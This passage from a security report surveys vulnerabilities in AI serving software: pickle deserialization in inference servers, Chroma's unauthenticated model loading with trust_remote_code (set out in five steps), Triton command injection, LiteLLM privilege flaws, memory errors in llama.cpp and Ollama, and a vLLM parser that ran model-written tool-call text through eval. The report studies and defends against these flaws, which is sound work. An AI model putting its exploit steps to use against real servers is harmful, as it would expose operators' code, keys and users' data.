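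Modular chose msgpack, a compact binary format that covers much the same kinds of data as JSON and is just as safe if the program uses only the basic types. But developers who move a large codebase to msgpack are tempted to keep pickle for whatever msgpack can't express, and an attacker can then still reach it. CERT/CC's proposed patch for SGLang had this weakness. It tried to read each message as msgpack and, if that failed, as a pickle. An attacker's pickle is not valid msgpack, so the server would still load it as a pickle. Orca accepted this as a temporary measure only because the same patch made the socket listen on 127.0.0.1.

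LMCache, which stores KV caches so that several inference servers can reuse them, had a less visible version of the problem. Its messages used msgpack, which lets an application define extension types, each consisting of a number and raw bytes that the application decodes itself. LMCache decoded one of these types with pickle. A reviewer who looked only at the message format would have concluded that the channel was safe.

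NVIDIA kept pickle in TensorRT-LLM but began to sign the messages, in version 0.18.2. The method is called HMAC. Sender and receiver share a secret key k, and for each message m the sender computes a short tag

t = HMAC(k, m)

with a hash function, and sends m and t together. The receiver computes the tag again from its own copy of k, and deserializes m only if the two tags match. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for a new message. Unlike LMDeploy's type test, this check takes place before pickle reads anything.

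Security then depends on keeping the key secret. An SGLang maintainer who studied TensorRT-LLM's code reported that the server creates the key when it starts and gives it to the other machines in an environment variable. Every worker therefore holds the key, and an attacker who breaks into one can sign pickles for all the others. If the workers used JSON instead, the attacker could send them false instructions but not code.

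vLLM's developers left the old code as it was and made a new engine the default. Oligo counts this as a fix, whereas The Hacker News describes the flaw as addressed but not fixed. OSV supports the second description: it lists releases up to 0.9.2 as affected and gives 0.10.0 as the first fixed version, so a change of default alone evidently did not count. vLLM did not abandon pickle, either. Hill's change covers its use in both the shared-memory channel and the ZeroMQ channel.

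An easier fix is to keep pickle but restrict which functions it may call. zwang86 (2026) proposed this for SGLang in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, with one list of permitted modules and another of forbidden functions. The added checks took 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, which more than doubled the reading time for a 31-byte message but added about 4% for a list of 1,000 numbers. Both delays are negligible compared with the milliseconds that a network round trip takes.

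Another maintainer showed that an attacker could bypass the restriction by using permitted functions to obtain a forbidden one, and predicted "a game of cat and mouse" if the project kept extending the lists. zwang86 agreed and withdrew the change from the network channels, keeping it only in a script that replays saved crash reports. Those files already existed as pickles, and a developer has to open them by hand.

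### The same flaw in 2026

SGLang had more of these flaws in 2026 than any other program. Igor Stepansky of Orca reported two in February, both with a severity score of 9.8. CVE-2026-3059 is in the component that generates images and video, and CVE-2026-3060 is in the one that passes encoded images between machines. CERT/CC then found the flaw in the crash-report script, CVE-2026-3989. Orca counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that deserialize with pickle. The image and video component was new, and its vulnerable code dates from 5 November 2025, six months after the disclosure of the vLLM flaw that SGLang had inherited. Its socket listened on every network interface, on the port one above the public port. SGLang had a setting for choosing the address, but the code didn't use it.

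CERT/CC reports that SGLang 0.5.10, released in spring 2026, addresses all three flaws. In May, Antiproof researchers published two more involving pickle. CVE-2026-7301 is in the scheduler of the image component. Attackers can exploit CVE-2026-7304 without an internal socket, because an optional setting lets ordinary requests for text carry pickled code. The setting is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

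CVE-2026-14890 followed in July, in a subsystem that keeps backup copies of parts of a model. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) says the maintainers had started moving the code to msgpack. However, the option that selects pickle for internal messages was still on by default, and operators had to turn it off themselves. The maintainers had removed pickle from some of the places where it had been reported, but the next researcher found it in another.

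KTransformers, which runs large models partly on ordinary processors, received two CVEs for what appears to be a single socket. VulnCheck's *KTransformers Unsafe Deserialization RCE via balance_serve* describes a scheduler that, in versions up to 0.5.3, listens on all network interfaces and accepts pickles from anyone. The finder's proposed fix, *Fix unsafe pickle deserialization in gRPC PolicyServer (CVE-2026-26210)* (Chocapikk, 2026), was still awaiting approval in April. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) listed the scheduler's socket as vulnerable through version 0.6.3 and identified the code change that fixed it. OSV also lists 0.6.3.post1 as affected, so users need a later release or the current source code.

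In LightLLM, the flaw was in the machine that directs disaggregated serving. *CVE-2026-26220 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a channel that passed incoming data directly to pickle. The channel used WebSockets, a standard web technology, rather than ZeroMQ, so this kind of flaw is not specific to ZeroMQ. In March 2025, a user had warned LightLLM's developers about pickle in another channel. In September 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) recorded another critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM.

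LMCache's flaw became public in October. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that no fix existed and that attackers could exploit the flaw if the operator had given the server an address other machines could reach. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) soon listed 0.5.6 as the first version without the flaw.

| Program | Flaw | Affected versions | State of the repair |
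|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060, CVE-2026-3989 | Before 0.5.10 | Addressed in 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7301, CVE-2026-7304 | From 0.5.5 and 0.4.1.post7 | No patch at publication in May |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | Up to 0.5.14 | No patch on 16 July |
| KTransformers | CVE-2026-26210, CVE-2026-63767 | Up to 0.6.3.post1 | Fixed in the source code |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-26220 | Up to 1.1.0 | JSON replacement proposed in March |
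| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | 0.9.2 to before 0.16.0 | Fixed in 0.16.0 |
| AITER | CVE-2026-49121 | Up to 0.1.14 | Patch written, expected in 0.1.15 or later |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | 0.3.9 to before 0.5.6 | Fixed in 0.5.6 |

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists 0.5.14 as the latest affected version. The record dates from the day of disclosure, when no patch existed, so 0.5.14 may have been only the newest release at the time, and a later version number is not evidence that the flaw was fixed.

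### A design rule and its cost

These cases support four rules for channels between processes. Messages should use a format that can hold only data, with no fallback to pickle. The receiver should authenticate the sender before reading the message. Sockets should listen only on an address that outsiders cannot reach. The program should take its peers' addresses from its own configuration. LMDeploy and AITER are both examples of why this last rule matters. In AITER, a forged connection record could direct workers to an attacker's machine.

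A data-only message format, authentication and a private network address each help protect a server when another of them fails. With a data-only format, a stolen key doesn't let an attacker run code. Authentication keeps strangers from sending false instructions, and a private address limits who can try either attack. vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines, originally had none of these protections. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* notes that the integration's sockets listened on every interface and that operators couldn't restrict them to a private network.

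Replacing pickle mainly takes programming time. With pickle, a developer can add a field to an object and send it immediately. With a data-only format, someone has to define each kind of message and update the definition whenever the object changes. SGLang would need this in more than 20 places. PyTorch's tensors, the arrays of numbers that models work on, take extra work because msgpack doesn't support them directly, but a program can send a tensor as plain data, since it is only a block of numbers with a shape and a number type. Chocapikk's proposal for KTransformers does this with safetensors, a format made for this purpose, and combines it with HMAC, a restricted pickle reader and a default address of 127.0.0.1.

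With HMAC, developers don't have to rewrite their messages, but someone has to create, distribute and periodically replace the keys. SGLang's developers disagreed about which approach to use. The maintainer who had defeated the restricted reader preferred HMAC because it could later protect every channel that used pickle. zwang86 preferred msgpack because it removes the root cause. These flaws suggest that msgpack is the better long-term answer, but HMAC can protect a large codebase sooner, and a project can use it while replacing pickle.

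Some maintainers doubt that the problem is as serious as its severity scores suggest. ShangmingCai, who reviewed zwang86's change, argued that inference servers usually run in data centres on a "private/guarded network". Ray's developers long relied on a similar assumption. Some evidence supports this view. Most of the SGLang flaws require an optional feature, and Orca had seen no attacks that used the ones it reported. Red Hat scores the AITER flaw at 8.1, against NVD's 9.8, because an attacker would first need access to the cluster's internal network. In late November 2026, CIRCL's record gave a chance of about 1.5% that attackers would use the AITER flaw in the next 30 days, as estimated by the statistical model EPSS. Patching one channel may also achieve little while PyTorch accepts unauthenticated connections on the same machines.

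But a private network can't be trusted once an attacker compromises any machine on it. That machine gives the attacker the network access these flaws require, and AITER's flaw would then let them run code on every remote worker at once. The assumption that the network is private also doesn't cover LMDeploy or CVE-2026-7304, where an outside request could reach pickle through the public interface.

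The programs also did little to enforce the assumption. SGLang's image component and KTransformers' scheduler both listened on every interface. Orca judged that changing SGLang's address to 127.0.0.1 would have been enough to stop remote attacks on that socket, even with pickle still in place. That change has no drawback when all the processes run on one machine. When a model is spread over several machines, the socket needs an address that the other machines can reach, so the program has to authenticate its peers.

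## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

Loading a malicious model can run an attacker's code even on a server that doesn't use pickle on its internal channels. Many models come with program files, and the software that loads a model may run them. In 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could choose, without logging in, which model one of Chroma's servers loaded and therefore which code it ran.

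### What a model consists of on disk

A model is usually a folder of files. The biggest files hold the weights, and a short text file, `config.json`, describes the network, including its type, number of layers and vocabulary size. Many people download models from Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public site for sharing them and publishes transformers, a widely used Python library for loading them.

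The transformers library already contains the code to run common designs, so `config.json` only has to name the design. The inventor of a new design can add a Python file to the folder and an `auto_map` entry to `config.json` specifying which parts of the file the library should use.

| File | Contents | Can loading it run code from the file? |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | Settings, sometimes with an `auto_map` entry | No, but it can direct the library to a Python file |
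| Python file | Code for a design the library lacks | Yes |
| `pytorch_model.bin` | Weights in an older format based on pickle | Yes, unless the reader restricts what pickle may call |
| `model.safetensors` | Weights only | No |
| GGUF file | Weights and settings together, for llama.cpp and Ollama | Not by design |

A safetensors file begins with a list of the names, shapes and positions of its blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A program can read it without calling any functions named in the file, which removes the danger of pickle. GGUF files also hold settings, often including a template that arranges a conversation into a prompt. These templates use a small programming language, so the program that reads one has to limit what the template can do. Neither format protects against memory errors in the program reading it, like the one Ventuzelo and Benazzouz describe in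 Ollama's model loader.

A folder with safetensors weights can still contain a Python file. The transformers library runs that file only if the calling program sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The library then downloads the file, copies it into a cache folder and imports it, which runs every statement at the file's top level. *CVE-2026-45829* (Lammerts, 2026) demonstrated this with a folder that held a `config.json` and a Python file but no weights. The library ran the code before stopping with an error because it couldn't find any weights.

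Some new model designs don't work without the option. The developer who loads the model normally decides whether to set it, but in Chroma the person sending a request could set it on the server.

### One request to Chroma

Chroma keeps texts and their embeddings in collections. Two embeddings are comparable only if the same model produced them, so each collection's stored configuration records which embedding model to use. Models also differ in how well they handle different kinds of text, such as technical manuals or short questions in several languages, and Chroma lets users name a model and pass options to it in the request that creates a collection.

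Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, described what follows from this for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI. The flaw, CVE-2026-45829, is in Chroma's Python server from version 1.0.0 onward. It works in five steps:

1. A client sends a request to create a collection, without any credentials. The request names a model on Hugging Face that the attacker controls and sets `trust_remote_code` to true.
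2. The server reads the request and hands the configuration to a function whose name suggests that it only reads JSON. The function also builds the embedding function, which means loading the model.
3. The server checks that each option is a simple value, such as a number, a piece of text or true/false. `trust_remote_code` is true/false, so it passes.
4. The loading library downloads the model and imports its Python file. The attacker's code now runs with all the access that the server process has.
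5. Five lines further down in the same function, the server checks the credentials and refuses the request.

Chroma's interface documentation marks this address as requiring a login. Lammerts repeated the attack on version 1.5.9, with a server that required a token. An ordinary request without the token got the usual refusal, but the malicious request got a general server error, because the missing weights had stopped the loading before the server reached its credential check. In the logs, the attack looks like a failed request.

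The attacker gains the environment variables, the keys for embedding services and cloud storage, and every document in the database. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45829* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) gives it 9.3 because an optional term in the newer edition of CVSS lowers the score when only demonstration code is public. Neither score reflects that the attack works only if the server has two optional libraries, transformers and sentence-transformers. Lammerts expects most people who host Chroma themselves to have installed them.

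### Why moving the login check is not enough

This flaw arose because the server checked the client's identity too late and let the client choose any model with any options.

The server has to read part of the request before it checks credentials, because it needs the collection's name to decide whether the client may create it. But Chroma's developers put the check after all of the reading, including the part that loads a model. Lammerts argues that they treated building the embedding function as lightweight parsing when it was a security decision. The fix is to read the name, check the credentials and only then read the configuration, which means moving one function call up a few lines.

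That repair would keep out unauthenticated attackers, but it would not fix CVE-2026-45833. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes this flaw in the request that changes an existing collection. The server first checks that the client has permission to update the collection, then passes the new configuration to the same model-loading code, so a client with that permission can still run code on the server. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 and goes back to version 0.4.17, so it is older than the late check in the request that creates collections.

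An operator who lets someone update a collection doesn't mean to give them control of the server. In the leave assistant described earlier, the program that adds new documents might hold a key with this permission. Anyone who stole that key could read the salary tables and take the database's cloud credentials, even if the key covered only the leave policies.

If the developers had instead restricted only the choice of model and left the check where it was, a stranger could no longer have run code. They could still have made the server download and load approved models, which takes up memory and time. This is a much smaller problem, so if a project could make only one of the two repairs, restricting the choice of model would be better.

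Lammerts describes a third route, which targets the server's users instead of the server. An attacker with a login stores a malicious configuration in a collection. When a colleague's program opens that collection, it reads the configuration from the server and builds the embedding function on the colleague's machine. Reordering the server's checks doesn't prevent this, because the client accepts whatever configuration the server sends. Configurations can be unsafe in either direction, so the client needs its own limits on which models it will load.

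HiddenLayer published three more Chroma flaws on the same day in June 2026. In these, the permission check runs at the right time but with the wrong information:

- In CVE-2026-45830, a client that gives a collection's unique identifier gets that collection whichever tenant owns it. According to HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026), the lookup drops its tenant filter when it receives an identifier.
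- In CVE-2026-45831, Chroma's only built-in system of user roles checks whether a user may read, but not where. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) notes that all the official examples use this system.
- In CVE-2026-45832, the older version of Chroma's web interface passes empty values for the tenant and database to the permission check. As HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) points out, no permission system can then limit a user to one tenant, and operators can't turn the old interface off.

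Each scores 8.8 and requires a login. None lets an attacker run code, but together they may make a Chroma key's restriction to one tenant completely ineffective.

### Which Chroma servers are vulnerable?

Chroma also has a server written in Rust, which the ordinary `chroma run` command starts and Chroma's Docker images have used since version 1.0.0. Both Tonglet and Lammerts found it unaffected, because it never runs the Python code that builds the embedding function. A Rust server that downloaded a model chosen by the client and ran the code inside it would have the same flaw, because Rust's protection against memory errors doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

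Tonglet searched for Chroma on Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and found that 73% of the exposed servers ran version 1.0.0 or later. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* overstates this finding by saying that 73% of internet-accessible deployments "are affected". The search counted only version numbers, and the Docker images for those versions run the safe Rust server. Some of the Python servers will also lack the optional libraries. The share of exposed servers that a stranger could take over through CVE-2026-45829 is therefore at most 73%, and could be far lower. Having a vulnerable version doesn't necessarily mean being exposed. Red Hat's AI products, for example, include a vulnerable copy of Chroma but don't run the Python server by default, according to the company's *CVE-2026-45832*.

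Lammerts published a test that could give a better count of vulnerable servers. It asks a server to load a model from a made-up location on its own disk. A vulnerable server replies that it can't find the location, whereas a server that checks credentials first rejects the request without looking for it. The test runs no code on the target, but anyone using it on other people's servers would need to consider whether they have permission.

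No fixed version had appeared by late October 2026. Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in open-source packages, still showed 1.5.9 as the newest release five months after it came out on 5 May. Snyk listed two critical and three high-severity flaws in that release, matching HiddenLayer's five. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) lists CVE-2026-45833 as affecting every release through 1.5.9, and OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), last updated on 28 October, gives the same last affected version for the flaw in collection lookup.

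Operators can switch to the Rust server in the meantime. Those who need the Python server can put a proxy in front of it to check credentials, but anyone with a valid login could still exploit CVE-2026-45833. Lammerts also suggests blocking connections from the server to Hugging Face if nobody needs them. An attacker would then have to get the malicious files onto the server's disk first. Two signs of a past attack are a connection to Hugging Face that nobody in the organisation started and an unfamiliar folder in the cache where transformers stores downloaded code.

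### Other inputs that turned into code

Chroma used a model's name to decide which code to fetch, but Triton could run a command contained in the name itself. FuzzingLabs used this Triton flaw, CVE-2025-23316, at Pwn2Own in 2025. Triton's backend for models written in Python starts a separate process for a model. To do so, it passed a line of text containing the model's name to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. A shell treats certain punctuation marks as the end of one command and the start of another, so a client could ask Triton to load a model whose "name" contained such a mark followed by a command, and the shell would run that command.

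Command injection flaws like this one are decades old, and so is the standard fix. The program starts the process directly and passes the name as a separate argument, so no shell interprets it. Limiting names to letters, digits and a few harmless symbols is a useful second barrier. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes CISA's assessment that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, but that nobody was known to have used it. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 25.08, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*.

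LiteLLM, the model gateway, had a flaw closer to Chroma's, CVE-2026-35029, in a web address for changing the gateway's settings while it runs. PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* explains that the gateway checked whether users had logged in but not whether they were administrators. Some of the settings name Python code for the gateway to load. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that researchers at the security company Check Point could use this to load malicious Python files from cloud storage. Here, too, a missing or misplaced permission check did so much damage because a value in a request could select code.

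The other flaw in Palmer's report, CVE-2026-59823, let a user redirect the requests that the gateway sends to AI providers. A gateway attaches the company's key to those requests, so whoever controls the destination can collect the key. A gateway can prevent this by tying each key to one provider's address in a file that only the operator can change.

Palmer says that versions before 1.83.9 have both flaws, but PointGuard AI, citing the project's own advisory, says that version 1.83.0 was the first to fix the missing administrator check. Version 1.83.9 is the safe choice under either account.

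An administrator check is good protection only if ordinary users can't become administrators. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three further flaws that, used in sequence, let an account with LiteLLM's default low privileges become an administrator and then run code on the server. The chain has a severity score of 9.9. This is a reason to keep any setting that loads code out of the web interface, even for administrators, and to put it in a file on the server. The drawback is that changing the setting then requires a restart.

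### When the server runs what the model wrote

vLLM had a flaw in which the attacker's code came out of the model instead of going in with it. Many applications let a language model call tools, such as a function that looks up an employee's remaining leave. The model writes the tool's name and the values to use, all as text, and the server converts each value to the type that the tool expects. For example, the text "14" becomes the number 14.

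Different models write these calls in different styles, so vLLM has a separate parser for each style. It added the one for Qwen3-Coder, a family of models for programming, in July 2025. Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141* traces the flaw to how this parser handled values it didn't recognise. If a value had no standard type and wasn't valid JSON, the parser passed it to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. An attacker could write a prompt that led the model to produce a tool call containing code, and the server would run that code.

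According to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, this could happen only if the operator had enabled automatic tool calls and chosen this parser, and the tool's definition left a value's type missing or unclear. A client may be able to meet the third condition itself, because in vLLM's usual interface it sends the tool definitions along with the prompt. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* gives the flaw a score of 8.8 and reports that the developers fixed it in version 0.10.1.1, released the day the flaw became public in August 2025.

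The model in this case may have contained nothing malicious, with safetensors weights from a reputable publisher. The mistake was to trust its output more than the prompt that produced it. Anyone who can write the prompt has some control over the output, so a server has to treat the output as untrusted input. Python's `ast.literal_eval` makes safe conversion easy because it accepts only plain values such as numbers, text and lists, and a parser can leave anything else as text.

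### Repairs

The Chroma flaws suggest that, until a server has checked a client's permission, it should do only what the check needs. It can read a name from the request, but it should not download a file, open a path or create an object that the client has chosen. A reviewer can apply this rule by reading everything that runs before the permission check in each function, including the code inside any functions it calls, because the line in Chroma that loaded the model looked like ordinary parsing.

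Tonglet and Lammerts propose different repairs for the options. Tonglet would remove the whole field that carries extra options. Lammerts would keep the field and delete five options by name, including `trust_remote_code` and the access token. A list of forbidden options is easy to add, but it goes out of date when the loading library gains a new dangerous option. Attackers could similarly get around the list of forbidden functions in SGLang's restricted pickle reader. Forbidding certain options would also still let the client name any model, including one with pickle weights, and the safety of loading those weights would depend on how the library reads them.

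A list of permitted options is safer. It can include Chroma's own settings for choosing the processor and scaling the embeddings, which are harmless, and the operator can add a list of approved models. A user who wants a new model then has to ask for it, which seems reasonable on a server that a whole company uses. This would annoy a developer experimenting alone on a laptop, but that developer can edit the list.

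Approving a model by name alone is not enough, because its owner can change the files later. Hugging Face gives each version of a model its own hash, computed from the contents. An operator can pin a model by giving the full hash of the version they examined, and the library then keeps loading that version. If `auto_map` points to code in a different repository, that code needs its own pin. Pinning ensures only that the server loads the files somebody reviewed, and those files could still be malicious. The pin also has to come from the operator, so Lammerts's list of deleted options rightly includes the one for choosing a version.

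Some models need their own code, so a server may have to run code that nobody has reviewed thoroughly. The server can run it in a separate process without access to passwords, keys, the network or the database's files. The main server sends this process a text and receives a list of numbers, in a format that holds only data. This greatly limits what a malicious model could do. It could still return false embeddings, and it would receive every text it converts, but without network access it could not easily send those texts anywhere. This setup uses somewhat more memory and is slower, and its security depends on the barrier around the process. That barrier is usually a container, and contestants at both Berlin contests escaped from containers through NVIDIA's toolkit.

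### What scanning can and cannot catch

HiddenLayer, which sells scanning software, recommends scanning model files before any program loads them. Tonglet argues that malicious Python files in model folders have recognisable features, and many of them do. A file that defines a neural network has little reason to open a network connection or start a system command, and a scanner can look for both. Scanners can also list the functions that a pickle would call and flag any that loading weights shouldn't need. Checking that a file is in safetensors format is easier still, because it doesn't require judging anybody's intentions.

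Judging code is much harder, because an attacker can disguise the name of a function or write a file that looks harmless and fetches the damaging part later. Legitimate code sometimes uses the same functions as malicious code, so a strict scanner raises false alarms and a lenient one misses attacks. For example, a detection rule in Lammerts's article would miss the article's own demonstration. The rule is for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns, and it requires `auto_map` and suspicious commands to appear in the same file. In the demonstration, `auto_map` is in `config.json` and the commands are in the Python file.

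Scanning also has to happen before the server loads the model. Chroma's Python server downloads directly from Hugging Face whatever model a request names, so a company that scans only the models its staff have chosen would miss the attacker's. It would have to block direct downloads and make its servers fetch models from an internal store of scanned copies. Scanning would not have helped with the flaws in Triton, LiteLLM's key handling or vLLM's parser, because the attacker needed no malicious model file.

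## How much harm comes from memory errors, and would safer languages prevent it?

Most of the flaws described so far are in Python code. Python normally prevents memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. These errors are common in the parts of AI infrastructure software written in C and C++. They are probably a minority of this software's flaws, since injection flaws were the largest group in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. But they can still do great damage, because several let a stranger run code on a server or read other users' prompts.

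### How a program writes outside its buffer

A buffer is a row of memory locations that a program reserves for some data. Suppose a program reserves addresses 100 to 103 for four numbers from a client, and the next address happens to hold the location of the function that the program will call afterwards:

| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7 |
| 101 | 2 |
| 102 | 9 |
| 103 | 4 |
| 104 | 5000, the location of the next function to call |

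To store number i, counting from 0, a C program calculates

address = 100 + i

and writes there. If the client sends five numbers and the programmer forgot to limit them to four, i reaches 4 and the fifth number replaces the 5000 at address 104. The program then runs whatever code is at the location the client chose. This is an out-of-bounds write. An out-of-bounds read goes wrong in the same way, but returns neighbouring data, such as another user's prompt. The value of i can also be too low. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026), llama.cpp's server accepted a negative number for a setting that controls how much old text to drop when the model's context is full, and this led to writes outside the buffer.

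A use-after-free occurs when code keeps using address 100 after the program has released addresses 100 to 103 and another part of the program has started using them. If an attacker's request has filled those locations, the code treats the attacker's data as its own.

Some programs do check sizes but get the arithmetic wrong. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger results wrap around to the start:

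stored size = true size mod 2⁶⁴

A block of weights of 2⁶⁴ + 2²² bytes, about 18 exabytes, therefore appears to be only 2²² bytes, or 4 megabytes. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-33298* describes this mistake in llama.cpp, where a model file with carefully chosen dimensions could pass the size check and later overflow a buffer. A similar miscalculation in llama.cpp's reader for GGUF model files let an attacker write at least 528 bytes past the end of a buffer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that the fix for an earlier flaw in the same source file missed some areas.

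C and C++ allow memory errors because a pointer, the value a program uses to refer to memory, is only an address. It doesn't record how long the buffer at that address is or whether the program has released it. The programmer has to write each check and release each buffer by hand, which can make programs fast but leaves room for mistakes.

Memory-safe languages do this work automatically. Python, Java and Go store each buffer's length with it and check every access. They also have a garbage collector, which releases memory only when nothing in the program refers to it. Rust checks lengths too, but has no garbage collector. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each buffer and rejects code that might use a buffer after its release. Sizes can still wrap around in Go, and by default in finished Rust programs, but the length check would then stop a write past the buffer's end. The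 program may still crash, so an attacker can sometimes interrupt the service.

### Redis and Ollama

The flaw that Wiz used against Redis in Berlin, CVE-2025-49844, is a use-after-free. Redis lets clients send short scripts in Lua, which is memory-safe, but the interpreter that runs them is written in C. Wiz's *CVE-2025-49844* attributes the flaw to insufficient checks on whether objects were still in use. A crafted script could make the garbage collector release an object that the interpreter still needed, and then run code outside the restricted environment meant for scripts.

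The bug had been in Redis for about 13 years. Wiz's *RediShell* gives it the maximum severity score of 10, although some other sources give it 9.9. An attacker must be able to log in, but of the roughly 330,000 Redis servers that Wiz found exposed to the internet, about 60,000 required no login, and the official Redis container doesn't require one by default. Redis released a fix on 3 October 2025. Operators who can't install it can block the two commands that run scripts, EVAL and EVALSHA, as the advisory forwarded by Openwall (2025) suggests.

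Rust would probably have prevented this flaw, though this is less certain than it would be for an ordinary program. A garbage collector manages memory for other code, and writing one in Rust often requires `unsafe`, a keyword that permits operations the compiler can't check. The flaw also shows that code written in a memory-safe language can still be exposed to memory errors in the program that runs it. Python's standard interpreter is also written in C.

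Ollama was already partly written in a memory-safe language when FuzzingLabs found the flaw it hoped to use in Berlin. Ollama's outer layer, which handles requests and files, is written in Go, and the engine that runs the model is in C++. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz explain that the Go layer accepted model files with oversized descriptive fields. The engine then copied such a field into a fixed-size structure without checking its length. It used `strcpy`, a C function that copies text until it finds an end marker, even if the text doesn't fit. This caused an out-of-bounds write.

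The same copy in Go or Rust would have stopped with an error, but writing half of the program in Go did not prevent the flaw because the copy took place in the other half. When data comes from an untrusted file, the border between the two languages is a trust boundary, so the engine should have compared the field's length with the available space immediately before copying, regardless of what the outer layer had checked.

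Even Ollama's Go code had a memory error. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, an out-of-bounds read in the code that converts a model's weights to another number format. A GGUF file lists the dimensions of each block of weights, and Ollama multiplied these to calculate how many numbers to read, without checking that the file contained that many. The conversion therefore read past the end of the buffer and saved the data there, including other users' prompts and the server's environment variables, in the new model, which an attacker could then retrieve. Go would ordinarily have stopped the program, but in this one place Ollama used Go's `unsafe` package, which turns off the language's protections.

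Cyera, which sells data-security software, gives the flaw a score of 9.1. The fix compares the number of elements with the buffer's real size before any conversion starts. Cyera says Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but the documented default is 127.0.0.1. The flaw is just as serious for any server that someone has opened to the network.

Errors in code that reads model files can also lead to code execution. *Lethal Language Models*, a summary of a Hack.lu conference talk, describes a researcher who didn't finish an Ollama exploit in time for Pwn2Own but later got it working. The exploit started from an error that only let the researcher flip individual bits in memory.

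### llama.cpp's RPC server and Triton's shared memory

llama.cpp can use the processors of several machines for one model. Each helper machine runs an RPC server, which receives instructions over the network and needs no login. Some of these instructions contain memory addresses, so the server has to check that each address falls inside a buffer that it has reserved for the client.

In CVE-2026-137567, blocks of numbers with no elements skipped this check. An empty block takes up no memory, but the instruction to copy one block onto another still wrote data at the empty destination's address, presumably because the source block determined how much to copy. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and lists build b12658 as the first without it. When the record appeared in late November, no exploit was publicly known and CISA did not list the flaw as one attackers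 had used.

Operating systems normally place a program's memory at random addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where to write. This protection, called address randomisation, fails here because the RPC server sends clients the addresses of its buffers on request.

An earlier flaw in the same server had much the same cause. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, the server skipped all its bounds checks when an instruction gave 0 as the buffer. The developers fixed this in build b8492. The exception for empty blocks came later and affects builds from b11450 onward.

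Rewriting the server in Rust would help only if its message format changed too. A Rust program can't write to an address taken from a message unless the programmer uses `unsafe`, and keeping the current format would require that. A better design would give the client a number for each buffer and let it specify a position inside that buffer. The server would then look up the buffer, and Rust's ordinary length check would cover every access, including those to empty blocks.

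Stopping the program when a check fails can also cause harm. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes a crafted block size that makes the RPC server fail an internal check. Such a failure usually shuts the server down, which interrupts everyone using the model but is much better than letting an attacker write to the server's memory.

The flaws that Wiz found in Triton, CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334, began with a problem in access control. Two programs on one machine can exchange data through shared memory, a named region that both can read and write. Triton lets clients use shared memory to avoid sending large inputs over the network. Its backend for Python models also has a private region, which the backend's C++ code uses to exchange messages with the process that runs the model.

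Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how an attacker could get into the private region without logging in. A very large request triggered an error message that contained the region's full name. The attacker could then give this name to the public shared-memory interface, which did not check whether the region belonged to a client or to Triton itself. After that, ordinary requests could read and change the backend's private data. This data included pointers, and changing them could make the backend access memory outside the region. Wiz withheld the final steps but concluded that the chain could give an attacker control of the server. NVIDIA fixed the problem in version 25.07.

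Removing the name from the error message would break this chain, but the region would then be safe only while its name stayed secret. The more important fix is to make the public interface refuse any region that belongs to the server. A memory-safe language might have prevented the last step, in which corrupted pointers lead outside the region. It would not have prevented the access-control fault, so an attacker could still have read users' prompts and altered the model's answers.

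### Ten flaws in llama.cpp

llama.cpp's memory errors affect many other products, because LM Studio, Ollama and hundreds of smaller projects use it as their engine. Two Cyera researchers presented ten flaws in it at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, in August 2026. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, explain that they looked at three places where one part of the software relies on another: the connection between an Android app and the C++ engine, the server's handling of web requests, and the descriptive fields in model files.

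They found the use-after-free errors mostly by reading code. They first worked out how a program normally loads a model, uses it and releases it. Then they imagined two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, and lined up their steps on a timeline. If one thread could release an object while the other was still using it, they looked in the code for a lock that would prevent this. If they found none, they wrote a test to see whether the error could happen.

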